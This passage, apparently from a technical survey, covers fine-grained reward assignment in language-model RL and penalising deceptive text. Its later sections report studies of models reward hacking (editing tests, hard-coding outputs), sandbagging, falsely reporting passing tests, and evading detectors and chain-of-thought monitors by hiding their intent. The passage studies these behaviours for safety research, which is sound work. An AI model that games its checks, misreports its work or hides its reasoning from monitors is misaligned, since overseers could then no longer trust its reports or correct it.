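Redistribution methods keep the judge's score for the response and change only how much of it each token receives. This can speed up learning, but it leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the token rewards add up to the same total (see the previous section).

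One such method, RED, scores each successive prefix with an ordinary reward model and gives each token the resulting change in score. This applies the subtraction from the toxicity experiment to every token. RED relies on the reward model's scores for unfinished text, so the 14.39% result above is a reason for caution.

Zhou and colleagues improved on DPO with T-REG, which uses the language model itself to score tokens. T-REG prompts the model once to write a better answer and once to write a worse one, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to each token of an existing answer under the two prompts. Tokens that are more probable under the "better" prompt get higher rewards, and these rewards guide how training distributes the whole-answer preference across tokens.

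Other methods use the model's uncertainty to assign credit. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) describes EAPO, which redistributes an answer's advantage according to the entropy at each token, with different rules for positive and negative advantages. The idea is that a token is more likely to reflect a decision if the model had several plausible continuations than if it was nearly certain what to write. EAPO beat three other ways of assigning credit on every reasoning benchmark tested.

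In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) object to redistributing reward according to a reward model's attention or Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Both methods depend on an auxiliary model whose mistakes the language model can learn to exploit. Entropy doesn't require an auxiliary model, but it doesn't indicate whether a token was right or wrong.

### Tracing checklist items to tokens

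A checklist provides more information than a single score because it gives a separate verdict on each requirement, but adding up the verdicts loses some of that information. On a two-item checklist, a coding report that mentions the failed tests but doesn't follow the requested format gets the same total as one that follows the format but omits the failures. Two methods from 2026 keep the verdicts separate and trace each one to the tokens responsible.

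*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains an extra model, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, to estimate how relevant each token is to each requirement. Its training data include answers that break a requirement. A language model produced some of these by making the smallest edit needed to make a compliant answer break the requirement. The researchers produced others by leaving the requirement out of the prompt, so that the answer would probably violate it. A strong language model then marked the relevant passages.

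During reinforcement learning, each token's reward is its relevance if the answer met the requirement, or minus its relevance if it didn't. The trainer standardises these rewards within the answer, averages them over requirements and adds half the result to the usual response-level advantage. Suppose one token out of ten has relevance 1 and the others have relevance 0. If the answer met the requirement, the relevant token gets a standardised reward of +3 and each of the others gets −0.33. If it didn't, the signs are reversed. The adjustments sum to zero, so they redistribute credit among the tokens without changing the answer's total.

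The method improved instruction-following accuracy over its baselines on several models. A weakness of the formula is that standardising enlarges small differences, so relevance scores that range only from 0.50 to 0.52 can produce advantages as large as scores that range from 0 to 1.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, avoid the extra model. Their method, MRTPO, has the language model process its own answer again under two contexts. Suppose the model has written a database query, and one program checks its format, another whether it runs and a third whether it returns the right result. To trace the verdict on whether the query runs, the trainer proceeds as follows:

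1. It samples a group of answers and computes a separate advantage for each of the three checks.
2. It writes down the information behind each check: the required format, the database's error message and a reference query.
3. It builds two prompts. One contains all three pieces of information, and the other leaves out the error message.
4. It feeds the finished answer to the model after each prompt and records the predicted probabilities at every position. The model writes no new text.
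5. At each position, it computes the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of probabilities. This is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.
6. It gives more of the advantage for this check to positions with larger distances, then repeats the procedure for the other checks and adds up the results.

The weight of a token in the last step is

weight = (1 − β) + β × (distance at this token / average distance in the answer)

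with β = 0.5 in the main experiments. If the check's advantage is −1, a token with three times the average distance gets −2, and a token whose prediction didn't change gets −0.5. The weights average 1, which preserves the answer's total. In one example, the model queried a table called "telefone", which didn't exist. Removing the error message changed the model's predictions mainly at that name, so most of the penalty fell there.

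The researchers compared MRTPO with GDPO, a method that computes the same advantages but spreads each one evenly. On database queries, MRTPO raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Gains were larger when prompts had five to thirteen requirements, reaching 2.4 and 3.2 points on a test with unfamiliar requirements. For tool calls, which had only two rewards, final accuracy was similar, but learning was much faster with MRTPO. After ten updates, models trained with MRTPO produced the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO.

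When Zhai and colleagues also shuffled the token weights within each answer, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 71.0%, slightly below its accuracy with evenly spread credit. The labels and total rewards stayed the same, so this is better evidence for token-level credit than most comparisons provide.

The method needs a check whose basis can be written as text, so it can't trace a reward for answer length, for example. The experiments all measured task performance, and none included verdicts from a language-model judge. The paper acknowledges that more efficient training also makes it easier to optimise a badly specified reward.

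### Process and outcome rewards in reasoning

Reasoning tasks allow a direct comparison of process and outcome rewards because a program can check the final answer, and the steps can be checked against a reference solution or by another model. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on school maths problems. The process reward was the fraction of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for answers more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

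| Reward | Final answers correct | Reasoning judged valid | Difference from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.49 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.49 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.64 |

Process rewards raised accuracy by ten points over outcome rewards, but the reasoning got worse. The paper's abstract describes the process-only reasoning as more valid and closer to the reference length, but the paper's figures contradict this. The last two columns are much less certain than the accuracies because they come from 45 questions rather than 1,319.

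The judge in this experiment scored individual steps, but the trainer combined those scores into one number for the whole answer, so GRPO gave every token in the answer the same advantage. The ten-point gain therefore shows that more information about the reasoning helped, but the experiment didn't test whether credit should go to particular steps.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from partial credit. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% failed. A reward based on how many edits separated the output from the quotation let models learn even when they almost never produced it at first. This reward was also a single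 score per answer. When the desired behaviour is very rare, graded scores may help more than assigning rewards to specific parts of an answer.

CAPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, does place penalties on individual steps. A large language model, with at least 70 billion parameters, reads each maths solution alongside the correct final answer and lists the wrong steps. Each token then receives

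reward = C × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) − P × (1 if the token is in a wrong step, otherwise 0)

The trainer standardises these rewards across all tokens in the group. With majority voting over four critiques, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.8% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 31.2% for GRPO with a final-answer check and 31.1% for GRPO with a language model judging the whole answer. This suggests locating the errors helped, though the critiques also added knowledge from a much larger model.

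### Extra steps that earn partial credit

If correct steps earn credit, a model can increase its reward by adding easy ones. If two of three steps in a solution are correct, the process reward is 2/3. Repeating one of the correct steps raises it to 3/4 without improving the solution. Palandye and colleagues saw duplicated steps and overlong reasoning in the process-only model. Their length penalty allowed some extra steps, since a solution with a four-step reference could have six steps before the penalty applied.

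Fine-Grained RLHF has a similar weakness, because enough true but trivial sentences can offset the penalty for a false one. Its relevance reward discouraged such padding. Without it, average answer length rose from 102 to 179, and the model copied large amounts of text from the passages.

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of overly large process penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B by keeping C at 2 and varying P. With P = 1, a wrong step in a correct answer gets +1 and an unflagged step in a wrong answer gets 0, so reaching the correct answer still matters most. With P = 5, the wrong step gets −3, so the model does better with a failed answer made of unflagged steps than with a correct answer that contains an error.

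During training with P = 5, answers became longer and the average reward per token rose, while accuracy fell. The model had learned to write long sequences of simple, correct steps that didn't solve the problem. Raising P from 1 to 5 lowered accuracy from 23.9% to 16.6% on one competition benchmark and from 19.1% to 15.1% on another. A very small penalty, P = 0.1, also did slightly worse than P = 1 on average, so the step verdicts were useful at a moderate weight.

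Both studies suggest keeping an outcome reward alongside the process reward. In the small-model experiment, giving the outcome reward a 10% weight lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but coincided with much more valid reasoning. The proportions need testing, however, because a mixture of 10% process and 90% outcome reward reached only 49.3% accuracy, lower than either reward alone. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, but random variation between training runs could also explain it.

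The clearest warning sign is a process score that rises while final accuracy stalls or falls. Longer answers are a weaker sign, because CAPO's answers also grew longer in its successful runs. Counting repeated steps, or deleting steps to see whether the solution still works, helps distinguish padding from useful reasoning.

### Segments cut in the wrong place

A unit that is too small may have no clear meaning on its own. Yin and colleagues give examples in which a token-level reward model assigned high scores to parts of words. In an answer about earthquakes that kept repeating its last sentence, the token-level model still rewarded some tokens in the repetitions, while the segment-level model gave the repeated sentences consistently low scores. To avoid segments that were too small, they adjusted the entropy cutoff. A cutoff of 1.5 produced smaller segments and a weaker model. Cutoffs from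 1.75 to 2.25, with average segments of 10 to 22 tokens, worked much better.

Units that are too large bring back the problem of whole-response scores on a smaller scale. CAPO starts a new step at each blank line, so the model's formatting determines how much text shares a penalty. Xie and colleagues suggest having the judge divide the answer into logical steps before scoring it, but their experiments used the blank-line rule.

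Developers can check for this problem by adding or removing line breaks in an answer without changing its words. If the scores change substantially, they depend on the formatting. Developers can also check how well human annotators agree, which is how Wu and colleagues chose clauses and sentences as their units. If annotators can't agree whether a unit is faulty, a reward model trained on their labels is unlikely to do better.

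### Token scores that follow surprise

Methods without token labels need another way to estimate how responsible each token is for the outcome. One option is surprise, the negative log-probability of the token the model wrote, but surprise can be high by chance. Suppose a model gives "pass" a probability of 99% and "fail" 1%, and happens to draw "fail". The surprise is 4.6, but the entropy, which averages surprise over all possible tokens, is only 0.06 because the model strongly favored "pass". *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* found that EAPO worked less well with surprise in place of entropy.

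*How Much, Then Where* tests whether its token weights for agents measure more than surprise. The experiment replaced words in the agent's actions with others of the same part of speech. In actions with positive credit, replacing high-weight tokens did 13.7 percentage points more damage than replacing low-weight ones. Sorting the tokens by surprise instead produced a difference of only 4.8 points. Among tokens with similar surprise, the method's weights still produced a difference of 10.2 points. Some of this effect may come from word type, since verbs and object nouns tend to have high weights and also to matter more.

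Another substitute is to tell the model whether its answer was right and see which token probabilities change. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) tested this on 400 maths solutions. The model processed each solution twice, once after a prompt praising it as correct and brilliant, and once after a prompt condemning it as wrong and terrible. If the changes measured responsibility for success, praise and criticism should have pushed the probabilities in opposite directions.

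Among the tokens that shifted noticeably under both prompts, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. The largest shifts were in words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while digits and mathematical operators barely moved. The researchers call this property counterfactual sensitivity. It shows which tokens respond to the added text, not which ones led to the answer.

To test whether the direction of these changes could still guide training, they gave the model the correct answer and let the largest changes override the sign of GRPO's advantage. This reversed the sign for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but training collapsed within about 30 updates. The reward fell from about 0.8 to zero, and the model endlessly repeated words such as "the" and "but".

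Their method lets the final-answer check set the direction of the update, but reduces the weight of the most sensitive tokens by up to 20%, then rescales to preserve the total weight. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks rose from 49.0% with GRPO to 53.7% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 71.2% to 73.3% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Maximum reductions of 50% or 100% caused collapse, probably because long reasoning still depends on connecting words. He et al. also found that increasing the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20% improved on GRPO, but by a smaller margin. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for mild reweighting than for the claim that these tokens should get less credit.

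These findings seem to conflict with MRTPO, which gives more weight to tokens whose predictions change. MRTPO removes one specific fact or requirement and keeps the other checks' information in both prompts, whereas the main test by He and colleagues adds general praise or criticism. But He and colleagues found the same pattern when they supplied correct and incorrect reference solutions, so the difference in specificity doesn't fully explain the conflict. They also studied mathematical reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, while MRTPO was tested on mostly shorter answers in which a program checks identifiable parts. MRTPO's success on database queries is therefore weak evidence that it would find the crucial step in a long argument.

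Even an accurate measure of influence may not be what a developer wants. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) points out that process reward models score whether a step is correct, not whether it caused the outcome. It draws on methods that hide part of an input and measure how the result changes. Influence is a sensible basis for credit in solving maths problems, but removing false statements requires judging whether each statement is correct.

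### Choosing a unit

The requirements in the table are those beyond ordinary training with one score per response. The shuffling test in the last two rows works for any method that gives tokens different weights.

| Unit | Source of labels | Cost | Typical failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked clause or sentence | People | Detailed annotation, and a reward-model score for every unit | Padding with easy, correct text | Answers lengthen while one type of error gets worse |
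| Learned segment | Preferences between whole responses | A new reward model, and tuning of boundaries and score corrections | Fragments without a clear meaning; longer answers | High scores for parts of words or repeated sentences |
| Reasoning step | Reference solutions or a larger model | Written solutions, or one or more critiques of every answer | Extra easy steps that don't help solve the problem | Process score rises while final accuracy stalls or falls |
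| Token, from a redistributed score | The response's existing score | From almost nothing, for entropy, to scoring every prefix | Credit for surprising or connecting words | Shuffling the token weights makes no difference |
| Token, from a checklist item | A verdict on each item | A relevance model, or 10% to 20% more time per update for Zhai and colleagues | Credit for tokens unrelated to the item | Shuffling the token weights makes no difference; high weights fall outside the text the check depends on |

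## Penalising the deceptive or harmful passage

Trainers can also use token and segment rewards more narrowly, to make a lie or a harmful passage less likely without changing the useful text around it. They define the fault, find the passage, decide how much of the text to penalise, and then check what the model writes instead.

### Defining the fault

A sentence can be false without being deceptive. Suppose the coding assistant wrongly reports that all tests pass. If it had read a log with two failures, the claim contradicts evidence it had. If it never ran the tests, the claim is unsupported. If the log wrongly showed every test passing, the claim is an honest mistake. A judge can tell these cases apart only by comparing the sentence with what the assistant had seen. A fact-checker that compares the sentence with the outside world would penalise all three. The experiments on false claims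 below use such fact-checkers, so they are only indirect evidence about deception.

The definition must also specify whether a failed attempt counts. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding attempts from Qwen3-8B, using prompts that encouraged shortcuts such as weakening the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. They trained detectors on two sets of labels, one marking every attempted shortcut and the other marking only shortcuts that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

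A detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen shortcut above a randomly chosen honest attempt, so 0.5 is chance. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained on all attempts reached AUCs of about 0.95 or higher. Detectors trained only on successes scored between 0.13 and 0.65 on the same task, and most ranked shortcuts below honest attempts because their training data counted failed shortcuts as negatives. The gap was much smaller when the tests were read-only.

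### The push on each sentence

Suppose a detector correctly flags the third sentence of the false coding report. The table shows the advantage each sentence could then receive if all sentences are the same length. The middle column uses Zhai and colleagues' weighting formula, with half the advantage distributed according to relevance and all the relevance assigned to the third sentence.

| Sentence | One score for the response | Same total, shifted towards the lie | Penalty on the lie only |
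|---|---|---|---|
| Found the bug (true) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Corrected the leap-year check (true) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| All tests pass (false) | −1 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Interface unchanged (true) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The local penalty doesn't lower the score of the true sentences, but it also doesn't reward the model for admitting that tests failed. In the group of two honest and two false reports, scoring whole responses gave the false claim a total of −2 and the admission of failed tests a total of +2. The local penalty gives them −2 and 0. The probability taken from "All tests pass" goes to whatever else the model was likely to write there, which could be an admission, a vaguer claim such as "Testing is complete", or a sentence about something else.

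The trainer can give the unpenalised sentences a positive score by standardising the third-sentence scores across the group, which turns 0, 0, −1 and −1 into +1, +1, −1 and −1. But a report that never mentions the tests also scores 0 before standardisation, so this reinforces omitting the tests as much as it reinforces the admission. To favour the admission, the trainer has to give it a positive score of its own, for instance through a checklist item that requires the report to state the test results.

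### When the detector is wrong

Deceptive sentences are usually rare, which makes even a fairly accurate detector unreliable. Take 10,000 sentences, of which 200 are deceptive, and a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 180 of the deceptive sentences and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. In general,

share of penalties on honest text = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp]

where p is the share of sentences that are deceptive, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Here that is 490/670, or about 73%. Perfect recall would lower it only to 71%, whereas cutting false alarms to 1% would lower it to 35%.

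Of the monitors Jiang and colleagues built that need no extra pass through the language model, the most accurate caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false-alarm rate and 92% at a 0.1% rate. When their prompt didn't encourage shortcuts, only 0.9% of attempts contained one. If the monitor were equally accurate on those attempts, 53% of its flags would be on honest attempts at the 1% false-alarm rate, and 11% at the 0.1% rate.

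These percentages overstate the damage if the false alarms are random. In the worked example, a deceptive sentence has a 90% chance of a penalty and an honest one 5%, so the average penalty per sentence is still 18 times as large for deception. Random false alarms add a small average penalty to every honest sentence, which favours shorter reports. Systematic false alarms are more harmful. If the 490 flagged sentences include most admissions of failed tests, perhaps because the detector associates mentions of tests with deception, training will suppress the honest behaviour it was meant to encourage. Developers should therefore count the honest sentences that the detector flags and also read a sample of them.

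False alarms also add up when a single flag removes the reward for the whole response. If each honest sentence independently has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, an honest report of 20 sentences has a 64% chance of losing its reward. A penalty applied only to flagged sentences would affect one of the 20 on average.

### Sparing the true sentences

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, tested whether sparing true sentences helps. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B, and an automatic annotator marked every sentence as true or false. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences formed a preference pair. Plain DPO would promote any errors in the better answer and suppress any truths in the worse one. Mask-DPO leaves those sentences out of the loss, so the margin becomes

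β × [sum of log(π/π₀) over true sentences in the preferred answer − the same sum over false sentences in the rejected answer]

On 177 test questions, 49.2% of sentences were true before training, 68.4% after plain DPO and 77.5% after Mask-DPO. The same annotator supplied the training labels and these scores, but a separate fact-checker, FactScore, ranked the three models in the same order, at 19.4%, 23.4% and 25.6%. The counts also fit the explanation, since the plain DPO model wrote about 447 true sentences across the test set and the Mask-DPO model about 548, though the Mask-DPO model also wrote fewer false ones.

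The source of the answers mattered even more than the mask. When Gu and colleagues built the pairs from another model's answers, Mask-DPO reached only 59.4%. When they let the model consult a reference document while writing the preferred answers, but not the rejected ones, it scored 39.4%, worse than no training. Careful labels on individual sentences therefore don't compensate for text the model wouldn't have written itself under the same prompt.

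On biographies, a type of question not used in training, the share of correct facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. But the average number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, so some of the improvement came from saying less.

### Rewarding the correction

Instead of penalising a false passage, a trainer can reward the model for repairing it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) does this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One probe finds factual claims in text written by Gemma 3 12B, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When the estimate is high, the model sees the claim again in a separate context and chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewards the good ones.

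Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labelled the examples used to train the probes. Once trained, the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as Gemini per rewarded repair. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probes.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the model writing fewer of them in the first place. Inserting corrections as the model wrote reduced errors in later passages, which accounted for 35 points, and the corrections themselves resolved another 13. Achieving the 58% reduction also required choosing the best of 32 attempted repairs. A developer who uses the trained model without this monitoring should expect a reduction closer to 10 points.

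### One truthfulness verdict per response

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, obtained strong results from a much coarser signal. A verifier compares the whole response with retrieved web pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on this reward, which they compared with VeriScore, a continuous reward based on the share of a response's claims that retrieved text supports.

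| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary verdict | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

VeriScore gives partial credit, which the model earned by adding true but irrelevant facts and by making safe, general claims. A 0-to-10 rating from the same verifier had a similar weakness, because the model learned which styles the verifier rated highly. A binary verdict gives no credit for a response that is mostly true.

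Both rewards score whole responses and apply to every token, so the experiment doesn't compare a single verdict with penalties on spans. It does suggest that a more detailed score is not necessarily better. A trainer could combine the two approaches by using a binary verdict to set the response's total reward and sentence labels only to distribute it across the response.

The binary reward scores an answer that says nothing as highly as one that is true. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On a set of trivia questions where the model could say that it didn't know, it declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. This selectivity is desirable in an honest model. With a weaker KL penalty, however, training produced brief, uninformative answers. Tripling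 the KL coefficient β prevented this.

### Weighting the reasoning and the answer

The harmful passage in a response may be the model's reasoning, its final answer or both. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) first taught models to reason about why a request is harmful. They found that about 15% of the remaining failures were mixed, with sound reasoning before a harmful answer or faulty reasoning before a safe one. Plain DPO treats the reasoning and the answer as a unit.

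Alignment-Weighted DPO computes a separate DPO loss for each part. A judge model rates the harmfulness of the reasoning and of the answer in both responses of a pair, and the part with the larger difference gets more weight:

weight of reasoning = difference in reasoning / (difference in reasoning + difference in answer)

If the preferred response has reasoning that is 1 point less harmful and an answer that is 3 points less harmful, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.25 and the answer 0.75. The reasoning therefore gets more weight only when the responses differ more in their reasoning than in their answers. The formula can produce odd results when one response has the less harmful reasoning and the other has the less harmful answer. If the preferred response's reasoning is 1 point more harmful and its answer is still 3 points less harmful, the weights are −0.5 and 1.5. The negative weight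 correctly trains the model away from the more harmful reasoning, but it also means maximising a loss that has no upper limit.

The researchers attacked the trained models with 20 kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that produced harmful output.

| Base model | Attack success, plain DPO | Attack success, Alignment-Weighted DPO |
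|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.11% | 3.41% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04% | 0.58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00% | 0.81% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.78% | 0.91% |

Most of the improvement on Llama 2 and Mistral came from requests in other languages. On Llama 2, the success rate of these attacks fell from 26.4% to 4.1%, while plain DPO did better against unmodified harmful requests and persuasion. The differences on the two newer Llama models were small. General ability was slightly better than with plain DPO on Llama 3.1 and worse on Llama 3.2. The paper reports a large advantage in general ability on Mistral, but it gives plain DPO the same mean and spread there as on Llama 2, which suggests a copying error. Repeating the experiment with randomly assigned weights would show whether their placement matters.

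### Subtracting a monitor's score from the whole attempt

Jiang and colleagues also used their shortcut detector as a penalty during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve each programming problem, and its instructions said that printing the expected outputs counted as success. The tests were read-only. Each attempt earned

reward = R − λψ

where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

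The monitor reads internal activations from the final turn only, but the trainer subtracts its score from the reward for the whole attempt, and GRPO turns the result into one advantage for all the attempt's tokens. The main version of the monitor averages its eight highest token scores. These give some information about where the shortcut is, but training doesn't use it. The results therefore concern detector quality and penalty size, and a penalty applied only to the shortcut remains to be tested.

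With λ = 10, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 85.1% to 1.5% on held-out problems, and honest passes rose from 8.3% to 30.8% of attempts. Smaller penalties could fail completely. In runs that included problems solvable only with a shortcut, the cheating rate was 81.3% with λ = 0.5 and 81.6% with no penalty. The monitor detected the shortcuts, with an average score of 0.88, but a cheating solution still received a reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while a failed attempt received about −0.08.

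A large penalty weight magnifies small errors in a monitor's scores. Jiang and colleagues compared their monitor with one that reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. Late in the first 120 steps of training, the second monitor gave a score of 0.5 or more to only 2.9% of honest solutions that passed the tests. But the trainer subtracted the raw score multiplied by λ, so at λ = 10 the average score of about 0.2 for these honest solutions became a penalty of 1.99. This made their reward negative even though they passed the tests.

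As training continued, the model submitted code less and less often. The share of attempts with an empty solution file rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, and honest passes fell from 18.5% to 2.2%. Cheating was at zero by then, so a developer who tracked only the cheating rate would have called the run a success. Retraining this monitor on more complete labels prevented the collapse. Even with the researchers' own monitor, about a fifth of attempts were empty at step 360.

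The model can also learn to evade the detector. One detector used only the words in the code. It worked well at first, partly because the model often named the shortcut in a comment when it cheated. When this detector was used as the penalty, the model largely stopped writing such comments. By step 240, the detector's AUC on the model's passing attempts had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and the model cheated in 46% of those attempts. The activation monitor, which was not used in this training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts, so keeping a second detector out of training is a practical way to notice evasion. A detector that combined several features of the code, including whether the expected outputs appeared in it, also remained effective for 240 steps when used as the penalty.

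### What a local penalty can't reach

An omission has no tokens to penalise. If the coding assistant leaves out the third sentence, every remaining sentence is true, but the user still doesn't learn that two tests failed. A penalty limited to false statements would not apply to such a report.

To penalise an omission, the judge needs a list of what the report should contain and has to score the report as a whole, as Wu and colleagues did for completeness. If the trainer wants to attach the penalty to one token, the token that ends the report is the natural choice, because the omission isn't final until then. Training would then make the model less likely to stop at that point, but it wouldn't teach the model what to add.

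A local penalty can also fall too late in the text. The assistant may have decided during its reasoning to hide the failures, or it may almost always write "pass" after "All tests". Penalising the last word then does little to change the earlier choice. Extending the penalty backwards, as in DeepSeekMath's process-reward version of GRPO, can penalise that choice, but it also penalises true sentences along the way. If the penalty extends into visible reasoning, the model may learn not to write down its plan.

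Jiang and colleagues found some early signs of shortcuts. A quarter of the way through the final turn, their monitor had an AUC of 0.716 on problems with read-only tests. But the code written by then may already have contained part of the shortcut, so this doesn't show that the monitor can detect a decision before the model acts on it.

### Scoring a separate confession

One way to expose omissions is to ask the model about them afterwards and score the reply separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the main answer, a system message prompts the model to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score applies only to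 the confession's tokens, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer.

In the running example, the assistant could keep its full reward for the false report and earn another for admitting that two tests failed. An assistant that had said nothing about the tests would be asked the same question, and its confession would give a judge a statement to check.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn this reward. A model with a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling its grader maximises its expected reward by cheating. Even if the confession's judge is equally easy to fool, an honest confession has a higher expected reward than a dishonest one as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time, and a model that cheated can often support its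 confession by pointing to exactly how it did so.

An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by adding false word counts after them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so if it misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

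Training improved most kinds of confession but seemed to make one worse. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline. They also warn that a structured report may miss problems nobody thought to ask about.

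It matters that the question is about a specific answer the model has just given. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models without confession training to predict their own conduct from abstract descriptions of situations. Their direct self-reports understated harmful conduct and had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour.

The argument for honest confessions also assumes that false denials carry some risk. If a model can predict which faults the judge will miss, it can deny them, and checking that denial is as hard as checking the answer. The evidence so far comes from small-scale training, and a more capable model might predict the judge's mistakes better.

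Confessions don't discourage the original misconduct, because the model keeps any reward it gained by cheating. If a developer used confessions to penalise answers, training would discourage the model from confessing.

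## Whether to score the reasoning as well as the answer

A model's visible reasoning is useful because it reveals things the answer leaves out. If training penalises what the reasoning reveals, the model learns to reveal less.

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its output, which may be an answer, a tool call or both. A trainer can compute a penalty from either part and separately choose which tokens it applies to. Suppose the coding assistant makes the failing tests pass by hard-coding the expected dates. A judge could look for this plan in the reasoning, or read only the code and the final report. Under ordinary GRPO, either verdict becomes part of a single advantage for the whole text, so a penalty computed only from the report also applies to every token of the reasoning.

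### The case for scoring it

Scoring the reasoning can catch a fault near the point where the model settles on it, before it reaches the answer. The reasoning also gives the judge more information. For example, one report may come from a misread log and an identical one from a decision to mislead the user. The step rewards for correct reasoning described earlier use this extra information too.

Some developers also want to show users the reasoning, so it has to comply with the developers' usage policies. A model asked about a dangerous chemical might write out harmful details before deciding to refuse. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) suggests leaving the original reasoning unscored and showing users a summary written by a separate model instead.

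### The reasoning as evidence

The case against scoring the reasoning depends on how much unscored reasoning can reveal. Baker and colleagues measured this while OpenAI was training a frontier reasoning model, which had found two ways to avoid running unit tests in nearly every coding environment. They prompted GPT-4o to act as a monitor, and it caught 95% of these cases when it could read the reasoning as well as the model's actions and outputs, and 60% without the reasoning. Its precision was similar, at 77% with the reasoning and 81% without it.

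Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, argue that written reasoning is more informative on hard tasks than on easy ones. On easy tasks it often leaves out what influenced the answer, because the model can manage without writing it down. On hard tasks the model has to write out its working to succeed, so the relevant information must be somewhere in the text. This argument applies more to elaborate misconduct than to simple shortcuts, and it applies to fewer tasks as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

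### Penalising reasoning about cheating

Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model on coding tasks where it could edit the tests but was told not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. When the model was rewarded only for passing tests, cheating rose steadily. The model wrote out its intentions openly in its reasoning, and halfway through training a GPT-4o monitor that read only this reasoning caught almost every case.

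In a second run, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor didn't flag the reasoning. This model cheated less than the first and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that cheating had almost disappeared. Typically, the model discussed sensible ways to fix the code in its reasoning, then changed a test so that it passed trivially.

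The researchers also tried using the monitor as a filter, without training on its outputs. They sampled up to 32 attempts from a model trained without the penalty and kept the first one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised model produced more genuine solutions than the filtered model and cheated at about the same rate. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among the penalised model's accepted attempts began to rise quickly, while the filtered model's stayed low. By midway, however, the filtered model often failed to produce any attempt in 32 that the monitor accepted.

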